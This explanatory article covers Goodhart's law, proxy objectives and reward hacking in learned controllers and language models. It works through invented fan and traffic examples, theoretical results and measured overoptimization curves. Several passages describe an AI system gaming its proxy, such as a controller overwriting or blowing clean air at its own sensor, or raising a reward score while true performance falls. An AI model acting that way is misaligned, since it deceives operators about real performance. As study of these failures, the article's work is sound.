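# Goodhart's law and proxy objectives in learned control systems

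## How does selecting for a proxy weaken its link with the goal?

A learned controller is a system whose rule for turning sensor readings into actions comes from training, not from a programmer. Such a system might run the fans of a subway station or the signals at a road junction. Its designers usually train it on a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for their true objective, as a low carbon dioxide reading might stand in for breathable air. Selecting for high values of the proxy can weaken or even reverse its link with what the designers want.

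Goodhart's law, the usual name for this problem, comes from British monetary policy. At the end of the 1960s, the Bank of England asked one of its economists, Charles Goodhart, to find out whether people's demand for money bore a predictable relation to incomes and interest rates. The estimates, published in 1970, suggested that it did, both for M1, a narrow measure of money, and for £M3, a broad one that includes interest-bearing bank deposits. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the Bank then used his work to argue for lifting its direct controls on credit. If the relation was stable, and higher interest rates lowered the demand for money, the authorities could control money growth with interest rates alone.

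The new regime began with a consultative document of 14 May 1971, which Goodhart's retrospect *Competition and Credit Control* treats as a decisive break with the old system. Within a couple of years, his equation for £M3 had failed. Broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for, and by 1974 Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, was re-examining equations that a colleague at the Bank had judged a useful guide for policy. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the growth to the reform itself. Banks were now free to compete for deposits, and they offered such high interest rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by redepositing the money they borrowed, which increased £M3 without anyone buying anything. Goodhart was intrigued that the M1 equation kept working through the same upheaval, and that in other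 countries too the worst breakdown was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

Goodhart proposed his law half as a joke at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In a later note, which a central banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called it a throwaway line based on limited observation.

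Most people quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." but that wording comes from Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's paper on the audit of British universities. She took the idea from Hoskin (1996), who wrote in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad one. McIntyre (2000) rightly credits her with a more succinct and more general statement, but it loses part of Goodhart's meaning. Her statement is about a single measure and allows no exceptions, whereas Goodhart's describes only a tendency, and it is about a relation between quantities that was observed before anyone used it for control. Goodhart's 1975 wording is more useful for control systems because a learned controller depends on relations found in records from before it took charge. Donald Campbell, an American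 psychologist, had been making a similar argument since 1969, that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt both the indicator and the process it monitors.

None of these sentences explains how the relation between a goal and its proxy collapses. Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, proposed at least four mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, worked them out with small models and causal diagrams. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy. Below, V is the true value of a way of running a system, and U is its score on the proxy. The distinction between selection (only picking among options according to U) and intervention (acting on the world to raise U) matters throughout. Training a controller involves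 a lot of selection, and switching it on adds intervention. The controllers in the examples are all invented.

### Regressional

The proxy score U depends on both the true value V and noise, so selecting for a high U favors high values of both.

Suppose (an invented case) that the operator of an underground station tries out 1,000 fan schedules for one evening each and scores them by a single carbon dioxide sensor. A schedule gets a good score partly because the air was good and partly by luck, for instance because few passengers happened to stand near the sensor. Write the score as

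U = V + X

where V and X are independent, both normally distributed with mean zero, so that a positive V means better air than the average schedule gives. Since X is independent of V, the covariance of U and V is just var(V), and the variance of U is var(V) + var(X). For jointly normal quantities with mean zero, the expected value of one given the other is the known value times the covariance divided by the variance of the known quantity. Hence

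E[V | U = u] = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)).

With both variances equal to 1 the fraction is one half. (Symmetry gives the same answer without the formula: V and X are then interchangeable, so on average each accounts for half of any total.)

The largest of 1,000 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. U has a standard deviation of √2, so the schedule with the highest U scores about 4.58 on average, and its expected true value is half of that, 2.29. The schedule with the highest true value averages about 3.24, but the operator usually doesn't select it. The table gives the same calculation for smaller and larger trials.

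| Schedules tried | Winner's score (U) | Winner's expected true value (V) | Best true value available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

In every row, the winning schedule is well above average, and it improves as the operator tries more schedules. Its true value is always about 71% of the best available, a fraction equal to the correlation between U and V. The gap between its score and the air quality passengers actually get also grows. This mechanism alone therefore makes results look better than they are, but does not make them worse. A noisier sensor widens the gap. If the noise has a variance of 4, the winner scores about 7.25 but has a true value of only 1.45. Because noise raises the winning score, an operator who compared two sensors by their winning scores would choose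 the worse one.

Garrabrant calls this by far the most benign of his mechanisms but also the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the proxy and goal are not exactly the same. He advises still choosing the option with the highest score, but not trusting that score as an estimate of the option's value. A second measurement, with error independent of the first's, gives an unbiased estimate, which is why engineers hold back some data from training for testing.

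Selecting harder on a proxy can keep raising the expected true value even when the proxy's error is correlated with that value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analyse this case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. Suppose V and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. The expected true value among options that score above a high threshold m then approaches m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c). The numerator, a + c, is the covariance of the proxy with the goal, so if it is positive before selection, the expected true value keeps rising with the threshold. The correlation between the proxy and the goal nevertheless falls towards zero within the selected group. In the fan example it is 0.71 over all schedules, 0.38 among the top tenth by score and 0.30 among the top hundredth. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this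 combination "benign" Goodhart. It depends on the error having thin tails, and can fail if errors are occasionally enormous.

### Extremal

Very high scores may come from conditions unlike any in which someone has checked the score against the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this mechanism in two. In model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplified fit that was accurate over the observed range, and selection moves the system to where the neglected terms matter. In a change of regime, the process itself works differently beyond some point; their examples include a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. In both cases, selection for U finds extreme states, where U and V are related differently than in ordinary states. Neither case requires noise or any particular causal structure.

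A hypothetical traffic controller decides how many cars to let onto a ring road. Its designers score it by the number of vehicles on the road because, in their records, more vehicles got through per hour when the road was fuller. But those records come from days with light traffic. Above a certain density, cars slow down so much that fewer get through, so a controller selected for a full road will cause a jam while its score rises.

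In Garrabrant's geometric example, a proxy U and the true value V are correlated normal variables, but only points inside a circle around the origin are possible. Selection draws points at random and keeps the one with the highest U. At first, more draws raise both U and V. But V is zero at the point on the circle where U is highest, and with enough draws the selected point ends up near there. With a radius of 5 standard deviations and a correlation of 0.8, the selected point's V peaks at roughly 2.7 after several thousand draws. When U is 4.9, V can be at most 1, though random drawing would need tens of trillions of attempts to get that far. A training method that raises U step by step does not depend on a lucky draw, which is one reason to measure optimisation pressure (how strongly a process selects for high values of U) by the point it reaches rather than by the number of trials.

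The records will often contain no warning. *New paper*, a summary of the taxonomy from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that states with a very large U may be so rare that they can all have a small V without disturbing the overall correlation. A few hours of jammed traffic in several years of free-flowing traffic would barely change it.

### Causal

A proxy can correlate with the goal without influencing it, since the goal may cause the proxy or a third factor may cause both. Raising the proxy directly then improves the score but leaves the goal unchanged.

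In a hypothetical station, the operator uses platform temperature as a proxy for how stale the air is. Crowds heat the platform and make the air stale, so in years of records, cool platforms had fresh air. The operator then gives a learned controller the objective of keeping the temperature down and lets it control both the fans and the chillers. Chilling is cheaper than running the fans, so the controller uses the chillers to keep the platform cool, and the air stays as stale as before.

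Garrabrant's test for distinguishing this mechanism from the others is whether the problem disappears when one looks for existing cases with a good proxy value instead of causing them. An engineer who searched the records for cool evenings would find that the air was fresh on those evenings, because the platforms were empty.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places to intervene. A controller that acted on the shared cause, for example by closing entrances to thin out the crowd, would improve both temperature and air. But with the crowd held constant, the remaining variation in temperature would have little to do with the air, and continuing to steer by it could do harm. If the goal affects the metric through an intermediate step, acting on that step breaks the link between them. This could happen with a sensor in a side duct that the controller can flush. A controller able to overwrite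 the sensor's reading could also set the metric directly. Manheim and Garrabrant also point out that causal Goodhart requires no mistake. A developer with a correct map of wind speeds can still make it inaccurate by building too many windmills in one place. Similarly, new fans that redirect the air could make a sensor's position less representative than it was.

This mechanism matters in control systems because a controller wired to fans or traffic signals changes what its own sensors read from the moment it starts. Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he could not think of a good example of the mechanism in AI, but his reasons do not apply to control systems. He argued that most AI did not act in settings where the mechanism would matter, and that the errors were easy to avoid where it did.

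### Adversarial

In this case, another party breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. If one party selects on U as a proxy for its goal V, a second party with a different goal W has reason to make high values of U coincide with high values of W. The second party can do this through whichever of the causal structures described earlier it finds convenient.

In a hypothetical example, a junction gives the green light to whichever approach has the longest queue on its detector. The manager of a depot on a side street notices this and parks two vans over the detector loop there. The side street then gets long green phases all day while the queue on the main road grows, even though the record shows that the junction always served the longest measured queue.

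The depot manager had his own aim from the start. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this case from the "cobra effect", in which the regulator creates the aim by paying for the metric. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where the British offered a bounty on dead cobras and people began breeding them. A maintenance contractor paid a bonus for low carbon dioxide readings would be in the same position as the breeders. Goodhart adds in the reposted note that the authorities who set a target often want to show success too, and may tolerate manipulation when they notice it.

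### Objections to the taxonomy

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, makes two objections worth testing. It argues that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional case is not Goodhart's law.

The complaint that the adversarial category is too broad holds up. Garrabrant regards the adversarial mechanism as the main one behind Goodhart's original observation, and the banks of 1972 did have their own aims, but they were competing for market share. Goodhart's account doesn't require them to have known or cared that the Bank of England was watching £M3, whereas the depot manager's trick depends on knowing what the detector does. A category that includes both cases gives little guidance on remedies, because keeping the metric secret might stop the manager but would not have changed what the banks did.

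The boundary between adversarial and causal Goodhart is also unstable. If a fan controller blows clean air at its own sensor, the failure is causal Goodhart by manipulation of the metric when the controller is considered the operator's tool. It is a cobra effect, which is adversarial, when the controller is considered an agent that the operator gave a goal through a reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour in training. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the classification of a teacher who alters test scores likewise depends on whether the teacher is the regulator or an agent. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) treats agents' responses to a scoring rule as causal Goodhart, although an agent's response to an incentive looks adversarial by the 2018 definitions. Answering the objections, David Manheim agreed that the adversarial category was less clear than the others, and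 argued that every failure among several agents is a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, "adversarial" identifies whose actions caused the failure, while the other three categories describe how the link between proxy and goal failed. An engineer investigating a fault needs to know both, but they should be classified separately.

In the fan example, the correlation between score and true value drops from 0.71 across all schedules to 0.30 among the top hundredth, although each extra point of score is worth half a point of true value at every level. The objection to the regressional case relies on that constant slope: if taller players are better on average at every height, picking by height works as well at seven feet as at six, so the measure is no worse than before. The reply mentions the drop in correlation in passing and sets it aside as not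 what Garrabrant meant, but it is close to what Strathern meant. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which discriminates less well between students the more everyone expects to get one. Similarly, a score that no longer separates the finalists has lost some of its use as a measure.

Regression of this kind does not fit what Goodhart saw. He noted that central banks tended to choose the measure of money with the most stable record, and one would expect a measure picked for its record to disappoint somewhat afterwards. But regression only pulls the chosen measure back towards the others, and gives no reason for it to end up behind them, as £M3 did behind M1. A lucky record was also not the main reason for choosing £M3, which the Bank preferred largely because it could break the measure's movements down into kinds of lending. Something besides noise was therefore involved, plausibly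 the bidding for deposits by banks that Goodhart described. The critics are right about the history, but the regressional formula is still worth keeping because it gives the size of the disappointment to expect from noise alone. The reply's proposal to reserve "Goodhart" for losses beyond the irreducible error itself suggests this use. For the winning fan schedule, the formula gives a value of 2.29, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. If the schedule turns out to be worth 0.5, the operator should look for one of the other mechanisms.

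The four categories are one scheme among several. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2019) matches them to a separate list of AI safety problems, and *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* (Mateusz) sorts the causes in a new way.

### The subway clock

None of the four Goodhart effects covers the failure of a learned controller in Peter Watts's science-fiction novel *Starfish* (1999). The controller ran a subway station's ventilation and had a perfect record until the day it failed to start the fans, and people who had got off a train suffocated. Everyone had assumed that it had learned an obvious cue. Instead of heat, movement or carbon dioxide, it had been watching a clock, which was out of action that day. In a Goodhart effect, optimisation breaks the link between proxy and goal. Nobody in the story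 was selecting for clock readings, the controller could not alter the clock, and nobody tampered with it to influence the fans. The failure also did not require an extreme clock reading.

The closest entry is the "ignored shared cause", which Manheim and Garrabrant list among errors that resemble causal Goodhart but are not instances of it. The hour of the day affects both the clock's display and the demand for air, so the two move together although neither affects the other. Once the hour is known, the display adds no information about the demand for air, and a clock that no longer tracks the hour provides none at all. But even this entry concerns someone who selects on the metric.

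None of the four mechanisms explains this failure, even if U is the controller's training score and V is its performance under all conditions. Garrabrant does count many cases of overfitting as extremal Goodhart, but while the clock kept time, a policy (a rule for choosing actions from observations) that relied on the clock would have scored about the same as one that relied on the crowd. Training harder on that score would have favoured the clock only if it happened to be the less noisy signal, and training less hard would not have ruled it out. The controller failed because the training conditions did not distinguish the two policies. It had learned a proxy cue, an input that accompanied the right action in training but did not make that action right. The cue then failed under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and those in use.

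## When does further optimisation of a proxy make true performance fall?

If a proxy's only fault is random noise, optimising it harder still improves true performance, but by less than the score rises. True performance falls only if the proxy has some other fault. The simplest such fault is omitting something the system's owners value.

### Values missing from the proxy

In another invented case, a controller divides 10 units of fan power between a station's platform, which gets a units, and its ticket hall, which gets b = 10 − a. The two places matter equally, and each extra unit of power does less good than the one before, so the true value is √a + √b. The only sensor is on the platform, and the proxy is a.

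| Platform (a) | Ticket hall (b) | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Up to a = 5, anything that raises the proxy also raises the true value. Past 5, the hall loses more than the platform gains, so the true value falls. By a = 7, a controller that started at a = 3 has lost all the true value it gained. Moving the last unit from the hall to the platform does the most damage, lowering the true value by 0.84, nearly two-thirds of the whole loss from the peak.

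In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when further optimisation of a proxy must make true performance fall. In their model, a person cares about several attributes and always wants more of each, but all of them draw on limited resources. The person gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine raises it step by step towards the highest feasible value. If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because as long as one is above its minimum, the machine can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes.

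That minimum may be tolerable. For the person's utility to fall below any given level, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The feasible states at or above each level of utility must also form a closed and bounded set, which means roughly that pushing the world far in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad. Diminishing returns guarantee this if utility and resource use are each sums over the attributes and the resources needed for an extra unit never shrink towards zero. The result then holds for every incomplete proxy and every optimisation algorithm. Without the boundedness condition, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a proxy that the machine pursues to the limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

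The fan example has diminishing returns, but its worst case is mild. The hall cannot get less than zero power, so the loss stops at 3.16. If people in an unventilated hall were in danger of suffocating, the same split of power would be a disaster. The theorem gives the direction in which optimising an incomplete proxy pushes the system, but an engineer has to find out separately how bad the worst case is.

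It also assumes that nobody changes the proxy along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of resource. If the controller wastes nothing, a proxy made of the currently most sensitive attributes guarantees improvement for small enough steps. At a = 3, the sensitivities are 0.29 for the platform and 0.19 for the hall, so the controller should raise a. At a = 5 they are equal, and the operator should stop or rewrite the proxy. This works only if the operator checks often enough to step in before the controller does harm. If the controller may waste resources, the best worst-case policy is to switch it off immediately.

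### Policies as points, rewards as directions

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the same fall in true performance geometrically. They consider systems with a finite number of states and actions and fixed probabilities of moving between states. Each policy takes each action in each state with some frequency, counted so that later moments have less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis for each state-action pair. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never choose at random.

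A reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action, so it is a list of the same length and can be drawn as an arrow in the same space. The expected reward of a policy is

J = Σ (frequency of each pair) × (reward for that pair),

which measures how far the policy's point lies in the arrow's direction. The true objective and the proxy are then two arrows. The angle between them, after removing any component that no policy can affect, measures how much they disagree. At an angle of zero they rank all policies identically.

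In an invented example, a fan controller distinguishes two states, peak and off-peak, which each take up half the day. Let x be the share of peak time during which it runs the fans at full speed, and y the same share for off-peak time. Each possible policy is then a point (x, y) in a square. The proxy rewards air moved and equals x + 0.3y. But off-peak running keeps the neighbours awake, which outweighs its benefit, so the true value is x − 0.3y. The directions in which the proxy and the true value increase fastest are about 33 degrees apart.

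Training starts at x = y = 0.5 and follows the steepest increase in the proxy, adding 0.3 to y for every 1 it adds to x. The true value rises from 0.35 to 0.805 by the time x reaches 1 and y reaches 0.65. x can't increase further because the fans are already running at full speed for the whole of the peak. The proxy can now rise only through y, so training raises y to 1, and the true value falls to 0.70.

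The general argument has the same steps. While the path is inside the solid, following the proxy's arrow also raises the true reward, as long as the angle between the two arrows is less than 90 degrees. At a face, the path continues in the direction along the face that raises the proxy fastest, which may point away from the true arrow. Each further face turns the path further from the proxy's arrow, so a fall in true reward becomes more likely as optimisation continues. A fall is also more likely when the angle between the arrows is larger. In this geometry, each split of fan power between platform and hall is a separate action with its own fixed reward, so a policy that always uses one split already sits at a corner. The fan example is therefore not a counterexample, even though true value began to fall there with neither share at its limit.

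A stopping rule follows from this. Suppose the engineer is confident that the true arrow lies within an angle θ of the proxy's, and the path currently makes an angle φ with the proxy's arrow. Some permitted true reward then makes an angle of φ + θ with the path, and it starts to fall once that sum exceeds 90 degrees. Training should therefore stop when

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's arrow).

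In the square, the gain along the edge is 0.29 times the steepest possible gain. This is less than the sine of 33 degrees (0.55), so the rule stops training at the edge, where the true value is 0.805.

The rule is pessimistic because it stops optimisation when any permitted true reward would fall. Suppose the neighbours were deaf and the true value were x + y, which is also within 33 degrees of the proxy. Stopping at the edge would then leave the true value at 1.65 instead of 2.

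Karwowski and colleagues tested the account and the stopping rule in small simulated environments: grids, a walk along a cliff, trees, and random transition tables with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random reward functions and blended each pair to get ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their 30,400 data points. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

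The 19.3% figure does not measure how often real controllers fail, because engineers do not pick proxies at random and the count treats a tiny dip the same as a collapse. The rule's guarantee holds only if the true reward lies no further from the proxy than the θ the engineer assumed. In a large system, even the frequencies are hard to estimate. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall in true performance is essential.

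### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Ideally, a proxy would never need a stopping rule. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when such a proxy exists. The paper defines a proxy as hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy's expected value while lowering the expected true reward, and as unhackable if no such change exists.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. This second proxy sometimes gives a better policy and a worse one the same score, but it never ranks the worse one higher.

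That protection disappears once the robot is allowed to act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic and the kitchen every day, while a second cleans the attic and the bedroom on six days out of ten and otherwise does nothing. The second robot has a higher proxy score (1.2 against 1) but a lower true value (1.2 against 2).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If a controller may choose among all policies, including those that randomise, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true objective does, and useless ones that give all policies the same score. This is because, unless the arrows for the two objectives point the same way, some step from any interior point goes forward along one and backward along the other. The same problem arises if the controller considers only policies that already score well on the proxy, because that region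 also has an interior. But if the controller chooses from a finite set of policies, every true objective has some unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor useless.

Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never come near either of them. Skalse and colleagues accept that this is arguably too strict. A dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable simply because the robot could in principle score badly on dishes and solve climate change instead. They stress that a hackable proxy does not necessarily lead to hacking.

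*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a looser definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a baseline policy, meaning a known and acceptable way of running the system, and reward hacking occurs only when optimising the proxy gives less true reward than the baseline. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and notes that it is the less strict of the two. In the square example above, the true value falls at the end but is still twice its starting level, so this is not reward hacking under the looser definition if the starting policy is the baseline. The fan power controller that goes from a = 3 to a = 10 does end below its baseline.

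For an operator who already has an acceptable way to run a station, the looser definition is more useful. But the correlation it requires does not by itself ensure that optimising the proxy will preserve true performance. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The baseline produces the first two 49% of the time each, with true values of 0.9 and 0.6 and proxy scores of 0.62 and 0.48. It produces the third 2% of the time, with a true value of 0.4 and a proxy score of 0.64. Over the baseline's outputs, the correlation between proxy score and true value is 0.88. A system that always picks the highest score produces only the third output, so the average true value falls from 0.74 to 0.4.

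### Measured curves

The standard measurements come from language models, where researchers can easily vary optimisation pressure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, which are networks trained on comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true performance, labelled 100,000 comparisons with it, and trained smaller proxy models on those labels.

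They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, just as an operator might select a fan schedule. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the policy itself. For both, they measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, in units called nats. With d as the square root of that divergence, the true reward followed

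R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,
R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy.

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero gain at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero gain at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

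Training the proxy on more data gave a higher true reward and a smaller fall, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so a divergence limit found for one method does not apply to the other. Gao and colleagues also note that independent, normally distributed noise could not by itself have produced the fall.

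*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. The paper measured true performance by win rates that GPT-4 judged. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in performance is better established than the exact formula.

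In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much data a given amount of optimisation requires, a relationship Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. They treated a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true reward and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, a 500-fold increase in data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, would multiply the gain by only 1.4.

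Aouad and colleagues have strong evidence against faster growth, but weaker evidence for its precise form. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, the plain logarithm fit very slightly better for that proxy. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool of 8,192 per prompt instead of training a policy, and they leave tests with human judgements to future work.

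### The tails of the error

Occasional very large errors can make further selection lower true performance, even when the proxy omits nothing. Suppose the operator again tries each fan schedule for one evening, but the scores have no ordinary noise. The true values still follow a standard normal distribution, but on one evening in a thousand the sensor fails and adds 100 to the score.

| Schedules tried | Chance that the winner had a failed sensor | Winner's expected true value |
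| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 2.51 |

With a hundred trials, the sensor has probably never failed, and the winning schedule is good. With a thousand, the winner is more often than not a schedule that ran on an evening when the sensor failed. The true value recovers only when there are many failures to choose among, because every failure adds the same amount to the score and the best schedule among them wins. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that under very general conditions the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. In the table, the true value changes direction twice, and would still do so if the true values were capped, so that claim must need a further condition.

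If the sensor's failures had no common maximum, rarer and larger ones could keep dominating selection as the number of trials grew, and true performance might never recover. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as it does for a power law. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analysed a proxy equal to the goal plus an independent error. With a bounded goal and an exponential error, selecting harder eventually stops helping but does no harm, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between proxy and goal becomes negative among the top scorers, and further selection lowers the true value.

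The same correlation can therefore support very different amounts of selection, depending on how the errors are distributed. For a correlation of 0.99 and thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting no more strictly than the top 14%. For normal errors, their rule would allow selection down to about one option in 50 billion before the correlation became negligible. Both figures are rough guides, but they differ so much that an engineer can learn very little about how hard to optimise from the correlation coefficient alone.

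*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that limiting KL divergence does not solve this problem. Suppose that under the starting policy, the chance of an error above t is 1/t², so an error above a million has a one in a trillion chance. A policy that raises this chance to one in 100,000 increases the average score by about 20, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats from the starting policy. If the error were normal with standard deviation 1, the same increase in its average would require 200 nats. The rest of the time the policy behaves as before, so its true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the proxy reward grows without limit while the true value is no better than at the start. They also prove that loosening the KL limit raises the true value indefinitely if error and true value are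 independent, both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found scores that were close to normal. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores, but using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02 while adding 13 nats of KL divergence. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of the true value.

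Dependence alone can cause a fall, even if every distribution involved is normal. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions with right and wrong answers. Right answers have an average score of μ₁ with standard deviation σ₁, and wrong answers μ₂ and σ₂. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first improves with n and then declines. Wrong answers catch up at around

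n = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2(σ₂ − σ₁)²).

With averages one unit apart and σ₁ = 1, this comes to about 7 samples if σ₂ is 1.5, and about 3,000 if it is 1.25. Few engineers would think to measure such a modest difference in spread, but it changes the safe amount of selection by a factor of about 400. A difference in spread may also explain the curves of Gao and colleagues better than heavy tails do, since the scores of similar reward models look normally distributed.

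The effect also depends on the method of optimisation. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as before, whereas training under a KL limit could make the extreme errors in the example above ten million times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) accordingly finds that best-of-n avoids the most severe form of the failure, although the proof covers a class of moderately heavy tails that does not include power laws.

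### When a proxy is safe to optimise hard

Further optimisation of a proxy does not make true performance fall if the proxy ranks every policy the controller could adopt in the same order as the true objective, even if its values are wrong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always wrong by the same amount, which never changes which policy is chosen. With a short, fixed list of policies, engineers can check the order by evaluating each one against the true objective. An operator could do this for twenty fan schedules, but nobody could evaluate every possible policy for a controller that sets fan speeds continuously from dozens of sensors.

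For such a controller, whether further optimisation is safe depends on the proxy's error and on what the proxy omits. If the error is independent of the true value and has light tails, harder optimisation keeps helping. It also keeps helping if the proxy equals the expected true value given all the evidence, because any policy's expected true reward then equals its expected proxy reward. A score already discounted for noise by the regressional formula is a proxy of this kind. Aouad and colleagues use this equality in their proof, but they assume that the available options are unrelated to both the evidence and the true values. A controller that can influence its own sensors may violate both this assumption and the independence of the error. Omitting a value from the proxy is harmless if that value does not compete with measured ones for resources, or if something holds it constant.

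Outside these cases, safety depends on stopping optimisation in time. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe by maximising any proxy that does not carry an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. With the same proxy, a sufficiently limited agent can do better than the baseline. Finding how far optimisation can safely go requires either a bound on the angle between proxy and true reward or measurements of true performance during optimisation. Records from the baseline policy provide neither. The result of Aouad and colleagues indicates how fast this limit may grow with data. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats of divergence, or roughly ten times as many candidates in best-of-n sampling.

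## How can a controller learn the wrong cue even when its objective is right?

Even a perfect objective doesn't fully determine how a controller behaves. A policy's score depends only on how it acts in training, so two policies that act alike there get the same score even if they would act differently elsewhere. The subway controller in *Starfish* failed this way, and researchers have since produced similar failures in simulated cars, robots and video games.

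### Policies that training cannot tell apart

In a hypothetical case, an engineer trains a fan controller on camera images of a platform. The objective correctly balances fresh air against the cost of electricity. The images also show a kiosk, which its owner opens whenever she expects a crowd.

| Situation | Platform | Kiosk | Right fan speed | Policy that follows the crowd | Policy that follows the kiosk |
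| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morning rush | Full | Open | High | High | High |
| Midday | Empty | Closed | Low | Low | Low |
| Evening rush | Full | Open | High | High | High |
| Night | Empty | Closed | Low | Low | Low |
| Morning rush, kiosk owner on holiday | Full | Closed | High | High | **Low** |

The training data contain only the first four situations, and both policies act correctly in all of them. Ten more years of similar days would not distinguish the two policies. They differ only when the owner goes on holiday, and the kiosk policy then leaves a full platform with weak ventilation.

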